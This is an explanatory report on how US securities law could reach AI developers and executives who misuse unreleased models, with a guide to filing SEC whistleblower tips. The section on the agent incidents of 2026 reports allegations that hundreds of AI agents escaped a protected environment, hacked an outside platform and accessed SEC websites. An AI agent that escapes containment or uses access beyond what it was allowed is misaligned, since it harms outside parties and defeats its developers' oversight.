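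The Supreme Court confirmed in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that investors suing under Section 11 must show that their shares came from the offering covered by the faulty document. This becomes difficult once insiders' existing shares start trading alongside the new ones. Kasner, Musoff and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Skadden, expected this tracing requirement to become a focus of litigation during the year. Buyers must also sue within three years of the offering, which for Anthropic's shares means by November 2029.

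The SEC itself does not sue under Section 11. To bring a case over the same false sentence, it can use Section 17(a)(2), which requires only negligence, or Rule 10b-5.

### Funding rounds and shares held by staff

The ban on fraud applies to a private company's funding rounds, and also when the company buys back shares from its employees or arranges for outside investors to buy them.

Employees can be victims of such a fraud. In 2011 the SEC sued Stiefel Laboratories, a family-controlled maker of skin treatments, and its chairman. The SEC alleged that the company bought back shares from employees at low valuations while concealing that outside investors had valued it much more highly, and that shareholders lost more than $110 million.

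Whether buyers or sellers are harmed depends on what the company hides. Hiding good news harms employees who sell their shares, as the SEC alleged happened at Stiefel. If a developer hides a serious safety failure, it harms people who buy while the price is too high, including employees who pay to exercise their stock options, but benefits employees who sell at that time.

Under the SEC's Rule 701, a private company that sells more than $10 million of securities to its employees within 12 months must also give them financial statements and a description of the risks. The finance company Credit Karma paid a $160,000 penalty in 2018 for failing to provide this information under an earlier, lower threshold. Engineers at a private AI developer may therefore have these documents in their own files.

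### The cases on exaggerated AI claims

The SEC's AI cases have mostly concerned "AI washing", which means exaggerating how much AI a product uses or how well it works. *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) attributes the practice to competitive pressure on firms to look technologically advanced.

The first two cases came in March 2024, against Delphia, an automated investment adviser in Toronto, and Global Predictions, an online adviser in San Francisco, as Fortune (2024) reported. Delphia claimed to use AI to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC found these claims false and misleading, and charged both firms under the Investment Advisers Act because they were advisers who had misled the public about their services. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global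 Predictions $175,000, according to Quinn Emanuel, without admitting or denying the findings.

In Kubient's case, the lie helped sell the company's own shares. Kubient claimed in its offering documents that its fraud-detection software had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data and prevented far more fraud than rival products. The SEC alleged that the company had analysed no actual data.

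The SEC has also acted against smaller companies. The chief executive of Destiny Robotics, a startup promoting a humanoid robot and a hologram assistant, agreed to pay a $50,000 penalty and about $14,000 in profits and interest over claims she made to investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Company Settles With SEC for Allegedly Misleading Investors* (2024).

Presto Automation, then a listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. Ropes & Gray's *AI Washing Enforcement in the Final Days of the Gensler Administration* (2025) reports that Presto made false claims about the system in documents it filed with the SEC between 2021 and 2023. Presto presented the technology as its own when another company owned and operated it. It later introduced a version based on its own technology, but workers in the Philippines and India processed most of the orders. Presto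 reported a high rate of orders completed without human intervention. This figure was misleading because, as the SEC found, it counted only intervention by restaurant staff and left out the workers abroad.

Presto paid no penalty, because of its poor finances and its cooperation. The SEC relied on Section 17(a)(2) and on the rules for company reports, so it did not have to prove that anyone at Presto intended to deceive. One of those rules covers disclosure controls, the procedures that get important information to the people who decide what to disclose.

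The allegations against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, are much more serious. He told investors that the shopping app succeeded in 93% to 97% of cases, while the government alleges that the true automation rate was "effectively zero". According to Quinn Emanuel's summary of the allegations, he restricted access to an internal dashboard that showed the automation rate and prioritised investors' orders so that they would go through smoothly. If the government can prove this, the dashboard would contradict his claims, and the restrictions on it would help show that he knew they were false. The criminal court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026.

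Prosecutors brought the most prominent case of 2026 against executives of an AI company, the iLearningEngines indictment. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) points out that the alleged misconduct was conventional accounting and securities fraud at a company that promoted itself with AI. By Debevoise's count, the SEC had charged only one AI-related fraud case under its current chair by late March. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for April 2026* (2026) reports that in April the SEC filed a settled complaint against the payments company RYVYL and its two founders over false claims about blockchain technology. Such claims are closely comparable to exaggerated claims about AI.

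Other recent SEC cases mention AI developers without accusing them of anything. In September the agency sued fund managers who offered ordinary investors access to shares in OpenAI and SpaceX before any listing. One of them allegedly misappropriated at least $1.27 million of the $18.5 million he raised and spent some of the funds' money at a strip club, according to Gerut (2026) in *OpenAI, SpaceX investor funds went to strip clubs*.

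The SEC may be turning its attention to AI developers. Its enforcement director, David Woodcock, confirmed in October that it was examining AI companies' disclosures, amid investors' fears of a bubble fed by circular deals. *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures* (Prentice, 2026) quotes his warning that if companies do not disclose material information accurately, "then enforcement will be present". He named no companies. *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that SEC staff said in 2024 that their reviews of AI disclosures would consider, among other things, whether a company had a reasonable basis for its claims about AI's prospects.

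It is uncertain whether many cases will follow. The number of SEC enforcement actions fell again, to 348, in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). But the agency charged individuals in two-thirds of its standalone cases, which suggests that it is still willing to pursue executives personally.

### The 2024 inquiry into OpenAI

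The SEC has investigated whether a leading AI developer misled its investors. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC was examining his internal communications as part of its investigation, according to BusinessLive (2024). The agency had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December. It had also asked senior officials to preserve documents, according to Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024).

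The board complained that Altman had not been candid with directors, but for a fraud case the SEC would have needed a false or misleading statement to people buying or selling shares. OpenAI was reportedly arranging at the time for its staff to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, so there were buyers and sellers who could have been misled.

WilmerHale investigated the matter internally for OpenAI and reported in March 2024. OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had concluded the board acted because trust had broken down, not out of concern about the company's finances or its statements to investors. That conclusion covers only the directors' motives, so investors could still have received misleading information that the directors had not considered.

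The SEC has not announced charges or said that it has closed the inquiry. It generally has until late 2028 to seek civil penalties for statements made in late 2023, and it has ten years to recover profits from deliberate fraud. Charges look unlikely after so much time unless new evidence emerges.

### The agent incidents of 2026

Four nonprofits sued the largest American AI developers in November 2026 over a series of incidents involving AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that in July hundreds of agents escaped a supposedly protected environment at OpenAI and hacked an outside online platform, and that OpenAI discovered this only days later. The plaintiffs sued under California's unfair competition law, not securities law.

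California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November, according to Mark (2026) in *California is suing OpenAI over alleged AI-driven cyberattacks*. The incidents included OpenAI's agents accessing public information on two SEC websites, although OpenAI found no sign that the agents had used SEC credentials or reached anything confidential, according to Huamani and Burke (2026) in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*.

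No SEC case or shareholder suit over the incidents appears to be public. One likely reason is that OpenAI is still private, so investors can't point to a drop in a public share price to show what they lost.

A securities case would need someone who bought or sold shares relying on a misleading statement about containment, before the truth came out. An employee who knew that executives had learned of an escape and then assured investors that test environments were secure would have some of the evidence for such a case. A general warning about risk may not protect the company. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question. A developer that warns only that an event might happen could still mislead investors if it has already happened.

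### From a worry to a usable tip

Suppose an employee writes to the SEC that the chief executive is abusing an unreleased model and that investors would be appalled. The employee may be right, but SEC staff would have to find the fraud themselves. They need the misleading statement, its date, its audience and a document that contradicts it.

An employee in version B might have all four. On 3 March the company sends investors a funding presentation stating that no single person can run an unreleased model. An access log shows that the chief executive ran one alone on eleven days in February. In an email of 20 February, the head of security warned him that the two-person rule was not working. The investors pay for their shares on 30 March.

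The exact wording matters because a paraphrase can turn an aspiration into a promise or hide an exception. The date shows whether the statement was false when it was made and which sales it could have affected. The presentation went to people deciding whether to buy, which connects it with a sale of securities. A public blog post can also count if investors would be expected to rely on it, but a remark at a staff meeting makes a much weaker case unless employees were buying or selling shares.

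In this example the log contradicts the statement, and the email helps prove scienter because the chief executive received it before the presentation went out. An employee who has only the log could still report it and say who prepared the presentation and where the company keeps it. SEC staff could subpoena the rest.

The case can fail if the conduct began after the investors paid. If the chief executive first used the model alone in April, the presentation may have been accurate when they paid. The employee would then have to look for a later statement, perhaps in the documents for the next funding round.

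## Whether securities law reaches leaders who misuse a model

The Supreme Court held in 1977, in a dispute over a timber company, that abuse of power inside a company is not in itself securities fraud. A chief executive who secretly runs an unreleased model for a private political cause has abused his position, and many shareholders would be appalled, but anyone who reports him to the SEC has to show more than that abuse.

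### Mismanagement without deception

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Santa Fe Industries, Inc. v. Green* (1977), Santa Fe owned 95% of Kirby Lumber and wanted the rest. Delaware law let it complete a merger without the minority shareholders' consent, and it offered them $150 a share. Appraisers had valued Kirby's land, timber and other physical assets at $640 a share, according to the opinion on FindLaw, and the minority claimed their shares were worth at least $772.

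The shareholders sued under Rule 10b-5, but Santa Fe had sent them the appraisals. The Court held that the rule covers only deception and manipulation, and that the shareholders had suffered neither because they had all the relevant information. They could accept the price or ask a Delaware court to set a fair one. The justices worried that if an unfair deal counted as fraud, federal law would take over much of the company law that states had traditionally handled. They wrote that Congress had not tried to regulate "internal corporate mismanagement".

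The decision ended a common type of shareholder lawsuit. Open Casebook's *Securities Fraud and Insider Trading* notes that in the early 1970s shareholders brought most corporate lawsuits in federal court under Rule 10b-5, because Delaware was unreceptive to claims that directors had breached their duties.

Santa Fe told its shareholders everything, whereas the chief executive in the example hides what he does. This difference helps a fraud claim less than one might expect, because under *Macquarie* silence is not a misleading statement. Shareholders have also argued that disloyal directors deceive them by not confessing, but in 1986 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to treat a breach of duty as securities fraud on that ground alone. Otherwise almost every secret breach of duty would count as fraud, and *Santa Fe* would have little effect.

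Version A, in which the company has never said who may use its models, is therefore mainly a matter of state law. Directors and officers of a Delaware company owe it a duty of loyalty, and shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if that duty is breached. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Settles Cambridge Scandal for $190M* (2026) reports the settlement of one such suit, over claims that Mark Zuckerberg and other directors had mishandled a data scandal at Facebook, now Meta. Insurers are paying the $190 million, and the investors had sought at least $7 billion. The SEC does not enforce these duties, so a tip to the agency has to identify either deception or a breach of the rules for reporting companies.

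Version B includes a false statement. Version C leaves that out so that the effect of a private benefit can be considered separately. In version C, the company has made no promise about its models, and the executive has only taken computing power and other things of value for himself.

### Risks described as hypothetical

Reporting companies must tell investors about their main risks, and they usually write that a harmful event "could" or "may" occur. That wording can mislead if the event has already happened.

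Facebook's filings are the leading example. Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had paid an academic to collect Facebook data and create personality scores for about 30 million Americans. The SEC's *Facebook to Pay $100 Million for Misleading Investors About the Risks* (2019) alleges that Facebook discovered the misuse in 2015 but kept telling investors for more than two years that users' data "may be improperly accessed, used or disclosed". It also alleges that the company had no procedure for passing its investigation's results to the people who wrote its filings. Facebook paid $100 million without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC relied on provisions that do not require proof of intent to deceive.

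Investors brought their own case, and a trial judge dismissed it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, revived much of it in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). The majority reasoned that a reader of the 2016 annual report would have understood improper access as only a possibility, when Facebook knew it had already occurred. Investors did not have to show that Facebook's business had already suffered when it filed the report. Facebook lost more than $100 billion in market value within a week of the news coming out in March 2018.

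Judge Patrick Bumatay dissented from this part of the ruling because, in his view, a warning about future breaches does not imply that the company has had none. Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a business-oriented legal group that supported Facebook, argues that reasonable investors read risk warnings as forecasts and do not expect them to describe past events. The Justice Department supported the investors in a Supreme Court brief, arguing that an incomplete warning can falsely imply that the danger has not yet materialised. The justices heard argument and then dismissed the case in late 2024 without deciding it, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling still binds federal courts in California.

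In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026), found that the investors had adequately alleged intent or recklessness over the original misuse. Facebook's lawyers had argued that nobody would try to deceive the public through risk warnings buried in a long document that lawyers had drafted. The judge replied that companies file these reports to inform the market. According to MLex's *Investors seek class certification in US Facebook securities litigation* (2026), the investors asked in August to represent everyone who bought Facebook shares between February 2017 and July 2018. They first sued in 2018, and the case has not yet gone to trial.

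For version B, suppose a listed AI developer's annual report warns that "employees could misuse our unreleased models, which could harm our reputation", when the chief executive has already been misusing them for months. The warning would closely resemble Facebook's. The employee would still need some reason to think investors would care, such as government customers who would probably leave if they found out.

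The executive's knowledge would be easy to prove, because he misused the model himself and he signs the annual report. His company might argue that it should not be liable for his conduct because he was acting against its interests. The Ninth Circuit rejected a similar argument in 2015, in a case against the education company ChinaCast. Its chief executive had drained about $120 million from the company while assuring investors that its finances were sound. The court attributed his knowledge to the company because investors had relied on him as its representative.

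This route can fail if the warning concerns a different danger. The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of claims over Facebook's more general warnings about security breaches and its public image, because those warnings did not relate to Cambridge Analytica's misuse. By the same logic, a warning that hackers could steal a model would not become misleading if the chief executive used the model for politics. The route is therefore weak in version A, even though a listed developer's report will almost certainly contain some warning about misuse.

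A frank warning can also protect a company. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds, a software company, after Russian hackers had used its product to break into customers' networks. The judge rejected the SEC's claim that the company should have updated its risk warnings after earlier incidents, because it had already described the danger "in sobering terms", according to Morrison Foerster's *The SEC's Risk Disclosure and Controls Claims Against SolarWinds*.

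It is uncertain how willing the SEC is to bring such cases. In 2024 it settled with four companies over their accounts of cyberattacks, and in two of the cases it objected to hypothetical wording. Proskauer reported that two commissioners dissented and accused their colleagues of "playing Monday morning quarterback". The dissenters' side has since taken control of the agency.

### Broken promises about access and conduct

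The employee's most direct route under securities law is to show that the company made a false promise about who can use a model. The Hewlett-Packard case showed that a general ethics code is usually too vague to support a fraud claim. The Facebook and SolarWinds litigation shows which kinds of statements a court will accept as the basis for one.

Facebook and its executives had repeatedly assured users that they controlled their own data. They told Congress, for example, that users could choose who saw their posts and which apps received their information. The Ninth Circuit allowed claims over such statements to proceed. It upheld the dismissal of claims over statements about the company's broader goals of transparency and control, because those statements were not false when made.

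One part of that case is especially close to misuse of a model by leaders because it concerns private exceptions to a public rule. Zuckerberg announced in 2014 that outside apps could no longer collect data about a user's friends. The investors alleged that in the same year he and Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer, secretly exempted companies that offered Facebook something of value in return. When Facebook asked the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to dismiss other parts of the case, it did not challenge the claim that these exemptions made the promises of user control misleading.

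SolarWinds posted a security statement on its website, largely for customers, which said among other things that it limited employees' access to sensitive systems. The SEC alleged that access was lax. In July 2024 the judge dismissed most of the SEC's claims but let this one proceed. Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement* concludes that public statements about security can have legal consequences even if they never appear in an SEC filing. An AI developer's published safety policy could therefore matter to investors, although the developer may have written it for researchers and regulators.

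In version B, a flat rule that "two people must approve every use of an unreleased model" would give the SEC a strong case. The case would be weaker if the policy let "senior management" approve exceptions, since the executive might claim to have approved his own. "We intend to introduce two-person approval" is a promise about the future, and it misleads investors only if the company did not mean it or had already abandoned the plan.

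The person who made the promise may not have known it was false. In March 2017 a Facebook spokesperson told reporters that the company's investigation had found no sign of wrongdoing. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the investors' claim over the statement because they had shown only that he should have known it was false, not that he did. An employee should therefore record whether the chief executive approved the safety policy or repeated it to investors. Intent is much harder to prove if an uninformed colleague wrote the policy and the executive neither approved nor repeated it.

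A separate rule gives ethics codes a little more force at reporting companies. A company must disclose whether it has a code of ethics for its chief executive and senior finance officers, and must disclose any waiver, generally within four business days. A waiver is implicit if another executive officer learns of a material departure from the code and the company fails to act within a reasonable time. If the chief executive's political work breached a conflict-of-interest provision, and the general counsel knew and did nothing, the company may have broken this rule even in version A. The violation would be the false or missing disclosure of the waiver, so the SEC would not have to treat the code itself as a guarantee of good behaviour.

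Companies can reduce this kind of liability by promising less. A developer that deletes its sentence about two-person approval lowers its legal exposure without making its models any safer. A California law passed in 2025 limits this by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, but they still have considerable freedom over how specific to make it.

### Failed disclosure controls

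The SEC has sometimes penalised a company for failing to collect information, even when it identified no false statement. Activision Blizzard, a video game publisher, told investors that it depended on attracting and keeping skilled staff. Between 2018 and 2021 its business units had no common system for collecting and analysing workplace misconduct complaints, so managers could not judge whether the problem was serious enough to disclose. The company agreed to pay $35 million, according to the SEC's *Activision Blizzard to Pay $35 Million for Failing to Maintain Disclosure Controls* (2023). The sum also covered a breach of Rule 21F-17, because the company had required former employees to tell it if SEC staff asked them for information.

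Akin's *The SEC Reminds Companies Not to Forget the S in ESG* (2023) concluded that the settlement widened the range of non-financial information that companies may need to track. Cooley PubCo (2023) described the settlement as one of a series of cases in which the SEC charged a company over a "control failure" without alleging that it had misled anyone.

An employee could try the same theory in all three versions. Suppose a listed developer warns investors about misuse of its models, and its security team logs every use of the unreleased models. The team sends the logs only to the chief executive, so the lawyers and accountants who draft the annual report never see them. The SEC could object to this arrangement under the reasoning in Activision's case, even if every sentence in the report was true.

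The SEC's definition of these controls fits leadership misuse poorly, however. The controls must bring information to management, including the principal executive officer, in time for decisions about disclosure, but in such a case that officer already knows. The SEC would have to argue that a system fails if the only person who receives the evidence has a reason to hide it. That reading is sensible because the rule is meant to produce accurate disclosure, but Activision's settlement did not test it.

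The theory has also lost support. In her dissent *The SEC Levels Up*, SEC commissioner Hester Peirce (2023) objected that the rule covers information a company must disclose, and that the order against Activision never identified any. A year later, the judge in the SolarWinds case dismissed a disclosure-controls claim (Morrison 2024, *Cyber*). SolarWinds had a system for escalating incidents, and the judge did not accept that mistakes in using it proved its design was defective. The theory also can't be used against OpenAI for now, because the rule applies only to reporting companies.

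The SEC may have a stronger case based on the chief executive's personal certification. With each annual and quarterly report, he must certify that he has told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud, however small, that involves management. An executive who obtained computing power from his own company by lying about its purpose would find it hard to sign this truthfully. Political use without any theft or deceit might not count as fraud, so the certification helps the SEC more in version C than in version A.

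### Models and computing power as company assets

Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires a reporting company to maintain internal accounting controls that provide reasonable assurance that people get access to its assets only with management's authorisation. An unreleased model may be the most valuable thing an AI developer owns. If it counts as an asset under this provision, the SEC could pursue a company that let its chief executive run the model without authorisation.

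The SEC made a similar argument against SolarWinds. It claimed that the company's source code, databases and products were its most vital assets and that weak passwords and other poor controls had let attackers reach them, according to Willkie's *Court Dismisses SEC's Novel Cybersecurity Claim Against SolarWinds* (2024). The agency had already used the theory in a June 2024 settlement with R.R. Donnelley, a business communications company that had suffered a cyberattack, as Steptoe & Johnson PLLC's *New York Federal Court Refuses to Extend Accounting Controls Requirements* explains. Commissioners Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. They accepted that computer systems are company property but argued that accounting controls concern assets used in transactions.

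Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected the theory in July 2024, the first time a federal court had considered it, according to Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024). He read "accounting" as limiting the whole provision, much as the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) had urged in a brief supporting SolarWinds. On this reading, the law covers the controls that make a company's financial records accurate and complete, which do not include passwords. The provision's history supported this reading, since Congress enacted it in 1977 after investigators found that companies had kept secret funds for bribes.

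The SEC never appealed. In July 2025 it told the court that the parties had reached a settlement in principle, but in November it dropped the case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the decision was discretionary and does not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the agency gave no reason for the change. Engelmayer's ruling does not bind other judges, but it is the most detailed judicial analysis of the question, and the SEC has shown little wish to contest it.

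A trained model closely resembles the source code in that case. It is extremely valuable, but it may barely appear in a developer's accounts, because US accounting rules generally treat research costs as expenses when they arise rather than as an asset. The SEC would probably lose if it argued that unauthorised access to a model is in itself a failure of accounting controls.

Computing power is different because the company pays for it and records the cost. Suppose an executive in version C uses $5 million of rented computing time on a private project, and the company books it as research. The records then misstate how the money was spent. The SEC could allege that the company kept inaccurate books and lacked controls over its spending, without persuading a judge that the model is an accounting asset.

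The SEC has already applied these rules to an executive's misuse of expensive equipment. In 2016 United Airlines paid $2.4 million over a route from Newark to South Carolina that the chairman of the local airport authority wanted for trips to his second home. United needed the authority's approval for a hangar at Newark. United's chief executive approved the route outside the normal process, although the airline's analysts expected it to lose money. The SEC found that the company's controls had failed to stop a use of its assets that broke its ethics policies. The aircraft were carrying passengers normally, and a misused model might likewise be working perfectly. Because United settled, no judge reviewed the SEC's theory, and the *SolarWinds* ruling might now make it harder to defend.

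Individuals can also break the law by knowingly circumventing accounting controls. Vince McMahon, the former chief executive of the wrestling company WWE, signed two agreements worth $10.5 million to settle claims against him, and hid the agreements from the company's lawyers, accountants and auditor. In January 2025 he agreed to pay a $400,000 penalty and reimburse WWE about $1.3 million. For an employee at an AI developer, comparable evidence would be a false project code, a misleading purchase request or a lie to the auditors about who used the computing time.

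### Benefits for executives and deals with their other companies

Reporting companies must disclose what they pay their most senior executives, including perquisites such as private flights. Once an executive's perquisites total $10,000 in a year, the company generally has to report them. An item is exempt only if it is integrally and directly related to the executive's job, or if the company offers it to all employees on equal terms. The test is whether a benefit has a personal aspect, so the rule could cover computing power that an executive used for either politics or profit.

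Dow Chemical paid $1.75 million in 2018 for failing to disclose about $3 million in perquisites for its chief executive. It had left out benefits for which it could identify some business purpose, but the SEC's standard is stricter. An AI company's chief executive therefore could not avoid disclosure simply by claiming that his political project was also a useful test of the model.

The benefit's value is harder to establish because companies report perquisites at their extra cost to the company. Suppose an executive uses 1,000 chips for 100 hours. If the company rented them at $3 per chip per hour, the cost is $300,000, far above the threshold. If it owned the chips and they would otherwise have been idle, it might argue that its only extra cost was electricity. At about one kilowatt per chip and eight cents per kilowatt-hour, that is $8,000, which the company could omit if the executive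 had no other perquisites. Evidence that the work displaced a paying customer or forced the company to rent more capacity would undermine this argument.

A different rule applies if the benefit goes to another business the executive has an interest in. A reporting company must disclose transactions of more than $120,000 in which an executive, a director or a close relative of either has a material interest. If the chief executive let his own investment fund use the unreleased model for free, the company would have to consider what the fund would normally have paid. The SEC has been reviewing its rules on executive pay since 2025, so an employee should check whether these thresholds still apply.

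These disclosure rules make version C much easier to bring to the SEC than version A. An employee needs to show that a covered executive received a personal benefit above the threshold and that the company left it out of its report. To establish fraud, the SEC would also have to prove the usual elements. The chief executive of ChinaCast went beyond disloyalty by hiding his looting from people deciding whether to buy shares.

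The perquisite rules do not apply to private companies. But investors in a private AI developer normally receive financial statements, and US accounting standards require these to disclose material dealings with related parties. If the company raises money using statements that leave out a valuable deal with the chief executive's fund, investors may have a claim like the one in version B.

### Trading and market manipulation with a model's help

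A leader who uses a model to trade dishonestly could violate securities law, whatever the company has promised about how the model would be used. This is true even if the AI company is private, because the SEC can focus on the shares the leader traded.

Using a better model to analyse public information is not illegal. An executive who uses one to predict retailers' sales from public data and then buys their shares has better analysis than other investors, but he has not deceived the people who sell to him.

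Securities law may reach an AI executive who trades on confidential information. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), a lawyer learned that his firm's client planned to bid for the food company Pillsbury, bought Pillsbury shares and options, and made more than $4.3 million. The Supreme Court held that he had committed fraud by secretly using information that belonged to his firm and its client. An AI executive would be in a similar position if he used a model to search customers' private documents for unannounced mergers and traded on what he found. The SEC could also argue that the model's own forecasts were confidential company information, but this is less certain.

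This claim also requires concealment. The Court in *O'Hagan* noted that a person who tells the owner of the information that he plans to trade on it does not deceive that owner. An AI company's board could therefore weaken the claim by knowingly allowing the trading, although the executive might still breach other duties. The board's consent would not protect him if he traded his own listed company's shares while hiding important news from the market.

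*Santa Fe* also allows manipulation cases, which the U.S. Supreme Court described as involving practices that mislead investors by artificially affecting the market. An executive might direct thousands of agents to post false rumours about a rival, or to trade with one another to make a share look more popular than it was. The SEC would have to connect the agents to him and show what he meant them to do. An employee could help by providing prompts, logs and account names, and SEC staff could compare the dates of the prompts and logs with brokerage records the employee would never see.

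### Whether nearly any misconduct can become securities fraud

The Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine has popularised the phrase "everything is securities fraud". He means that almost any scandal can lead to a securities suit. A company does something bad and does not tell investors, its share price falls when the news comes out, and investors sue over the silence or over some reassuring sentence in an annual report. Leaders' misuse of an AI model could easily lead to such a suit.

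Supporters can defend this as a useful backstop. The people a company harms may be too scattered to sue or may not know what happened to them, whereas shareholders have lawyers and a visible loss, and the SEC has subpoenas. If the allegations against Facebook are true, deceiving investors was also wrong in itself, because they paid more for their shares than they would have if they had known what the company knew. A law against lying to investors would also be strange if it exempted lies about the most serious misconduct.

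Critics reply that this turns a law about honest markets into a general power to supervise companies. Peirce called the harassment reported at Activision deeply concerning but "not our concern", and noted that a federal employment agency and California were already investigating it. She also asked where the SEC's reasoning would stop, since if misconduct complaints must reach the people who write disclosures because the complaints affect staff retention, so must information about workplace amenities. Companies may then spend money on records that satisfy the SEC but contain nothing important to investors.

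The critics also object that the money goes to the wrong people. The proposed class in the Facebook case is made up of investors who bought shares during the period the case covers, so users whose data Cambridge Analytica took get nothing unless they also bought shares then. Any settlement comes from Meta or its insurers, so current shareholders bear much of the cost. A pension fund that held Facebook shares throughout and bought more during that period would partly be paying itself, minus the lawyers' fees.

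The critics have the better argument about controls, because the SEC's reading in *Activision* and *SolarWinds* had no obvious limit. They are less convincing about false statements. A developer that tells investors "no one can use this model alone" has chosen to make a factual claim, and the SEC can hold the company to it without deciding how AI developers should be run. Peirce's point about other agencies is also weaker for AI. Employment authorities can act on harassment, but no federal agency is specifically responsible for checking what a chief executive does with an unreleased model. That gap is a good reason for Congress to pass a law, but it does not give the SEC power that Congress has withheld.

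The objection about compensation applies less to the SEC than to private lawsuits. The SEC can send penalties to the Treasury or to harmed investors, and they deter equally well either way. Whether the executive pays personally or the company pays matters much more for deterrence.

### What a win would deliver

A successful case would punish the false statement or missing disclosure, but it might not change how the model is used. The SEC's settlement with Facebook included a court order that forbade further violations of securities law but did not regulate how the company handled data. The FTC's own settlement, announced the same day, imposed a $5 billion penalty and new restrictions on Facebook's privacy practices. Activision accepted an order to stop violating the SEC's rules, which did not require it to improve its workplace.

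In theory, a company could comply with securities law by fully disclosing the misuse, even if the misuse continued. For example, a developer could tell investors that its chief executive uses unreleased models for personal political projects. Few boards would want to disclose this, and having to choose between disclosing the conduct, hiding it and stopping it may influence a company more than the eventual fine.

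When the SEC acts against an individual, it can also seek to bar that person from serving as an officer or director of a public company. It sought such a bar against SolarWinds' head of information security, according to NYU's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures*. A bar could remove the chief executive of a listed AI developer, but it would not automatically stop him from running a private one, because the statute covers only companies with registered securities or a duty to file reports. OpenAI's planned listing would make the threat more serious for its leaders.

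Settlements can also change how a company supervises its leader. After Elon Musk claimed on Twitter in 2018 that he had secured funding to take Tesla private, he and the company each agreed to pay $20 million. Musk gave up the chairmanship for at least three years, and Tesla added independent directors and controls over his public communications. The SEC could seek a similar commitment from an AI developer, such as requiring independent approval whenever an executive wants to use an unreleased model. The SEC could justify this term most easily if the company had misled investors about that same safeguard. No SEC settlement with an AI developer has included such a term.

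An investigation may have a quicker effect than the final order. A subpoena for access logs would alert the company's lawyers, who would normally tell the board. Directors can do things the SEC cannot, such as cutting off the chief executive's access the same day or dismissing him. But the board must be willing to act, and at some AI companies the founder controls enough votes to replace the directors.

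### How the theories apply to the three versions

The table assumes that the employee's evidence is accurate and that the matter is important to investors. Version C includes a private benefit but no broken promise.

| Theory | Version A: no statement | Version B: broken promise | Version C: private benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk described as hypothetical | Weak, because a general warning may concern a different danger | Good if the company warned of misuse by insiders after it had begun | Possible if the company warned of theft or conflicts of interest |
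| Broken promise in a policy or code | Fails, except perhaps for an undisclosed waiver of an ethics code | Strongest route if the promise was specific and already false | Fails, except perhaps for an undisclosed waiver |
| Failed disclosure controls (reporting companies only) | Possible, but the theory has lost support | Possible as an addition to a false-statement case | Possible, and stronger if the executive signed a false certification |
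| Accounting controls and records (reporting companies only) | Doubtful for the model, possible for costly computing power | Same as version A | Good if the company recorded private computing costs as business costs |
| Undisclosed benefits and related-party deals (mainly reporting companies) | Possible if the political work used costly computing power | Same as version A | Strongest route if the benefit exceeded the threshold |
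| Insider trading or manipulation | Only if the executive also traded or manipulated the market | Same as version A | Good if the benefit came from dishonest trading |

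## Filing a tip with the SEC and claiming an award

Anyone can send the SEC a tip through its website, without a lawyer and without telling the company. The SEC pays an award only if the tip leads to a case with more than $1 million in sanctions, and an employee whose evidence made that case possible can still lose the award by mishandling a form or missing a deadline.

### From the tip to the decision

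An employee can submit a tip through the SEC's online portal or by mailing or faxing Form TCR (tip, complaint or referral), under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.21F–9 Procedures for submitting original information* (2024). Anyone using the portal who may want an award must answer yes to its questions about joining the whistleblower programme, according to the SEC's *Whistleblower Frequently Asked Questions*.

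They must also sign a declaration, under penalty of perjury, that the information is true to the best of their knowledge and belief. The declaration does not require certainty, but it is a good reason to separate facts from inferences. An engineer might state as fact that the chief executive's account ran the unreleased model on eleven days, and state as a belief that he was using it for a political campaign.

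People who first approach the SEC informally, for example by emailing an investigator, then have 30 days to file through the portal or on Form TCR. The SEC will excuse a later filing if they file within 30 days of learning about the requirement and the record clearly shows that they would otherwise qualify. Hiring a lawyer also starts this second 30-day period, because the SEC assumes that the lawyer knows the rules.

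An employee who wants to stay anonymous to the SEC must file through a lawyer. The employee signs a Form TCR and leaves it with the lawyer, who checks the employee's identity and submits the information. If the SEC suspects deliberate lies and asks for the signed form, the lawyer must hand it over within seven days. The confidentiality rule on FindLaw also requires the employee to reveal their identity to the SEC before it pays any award.

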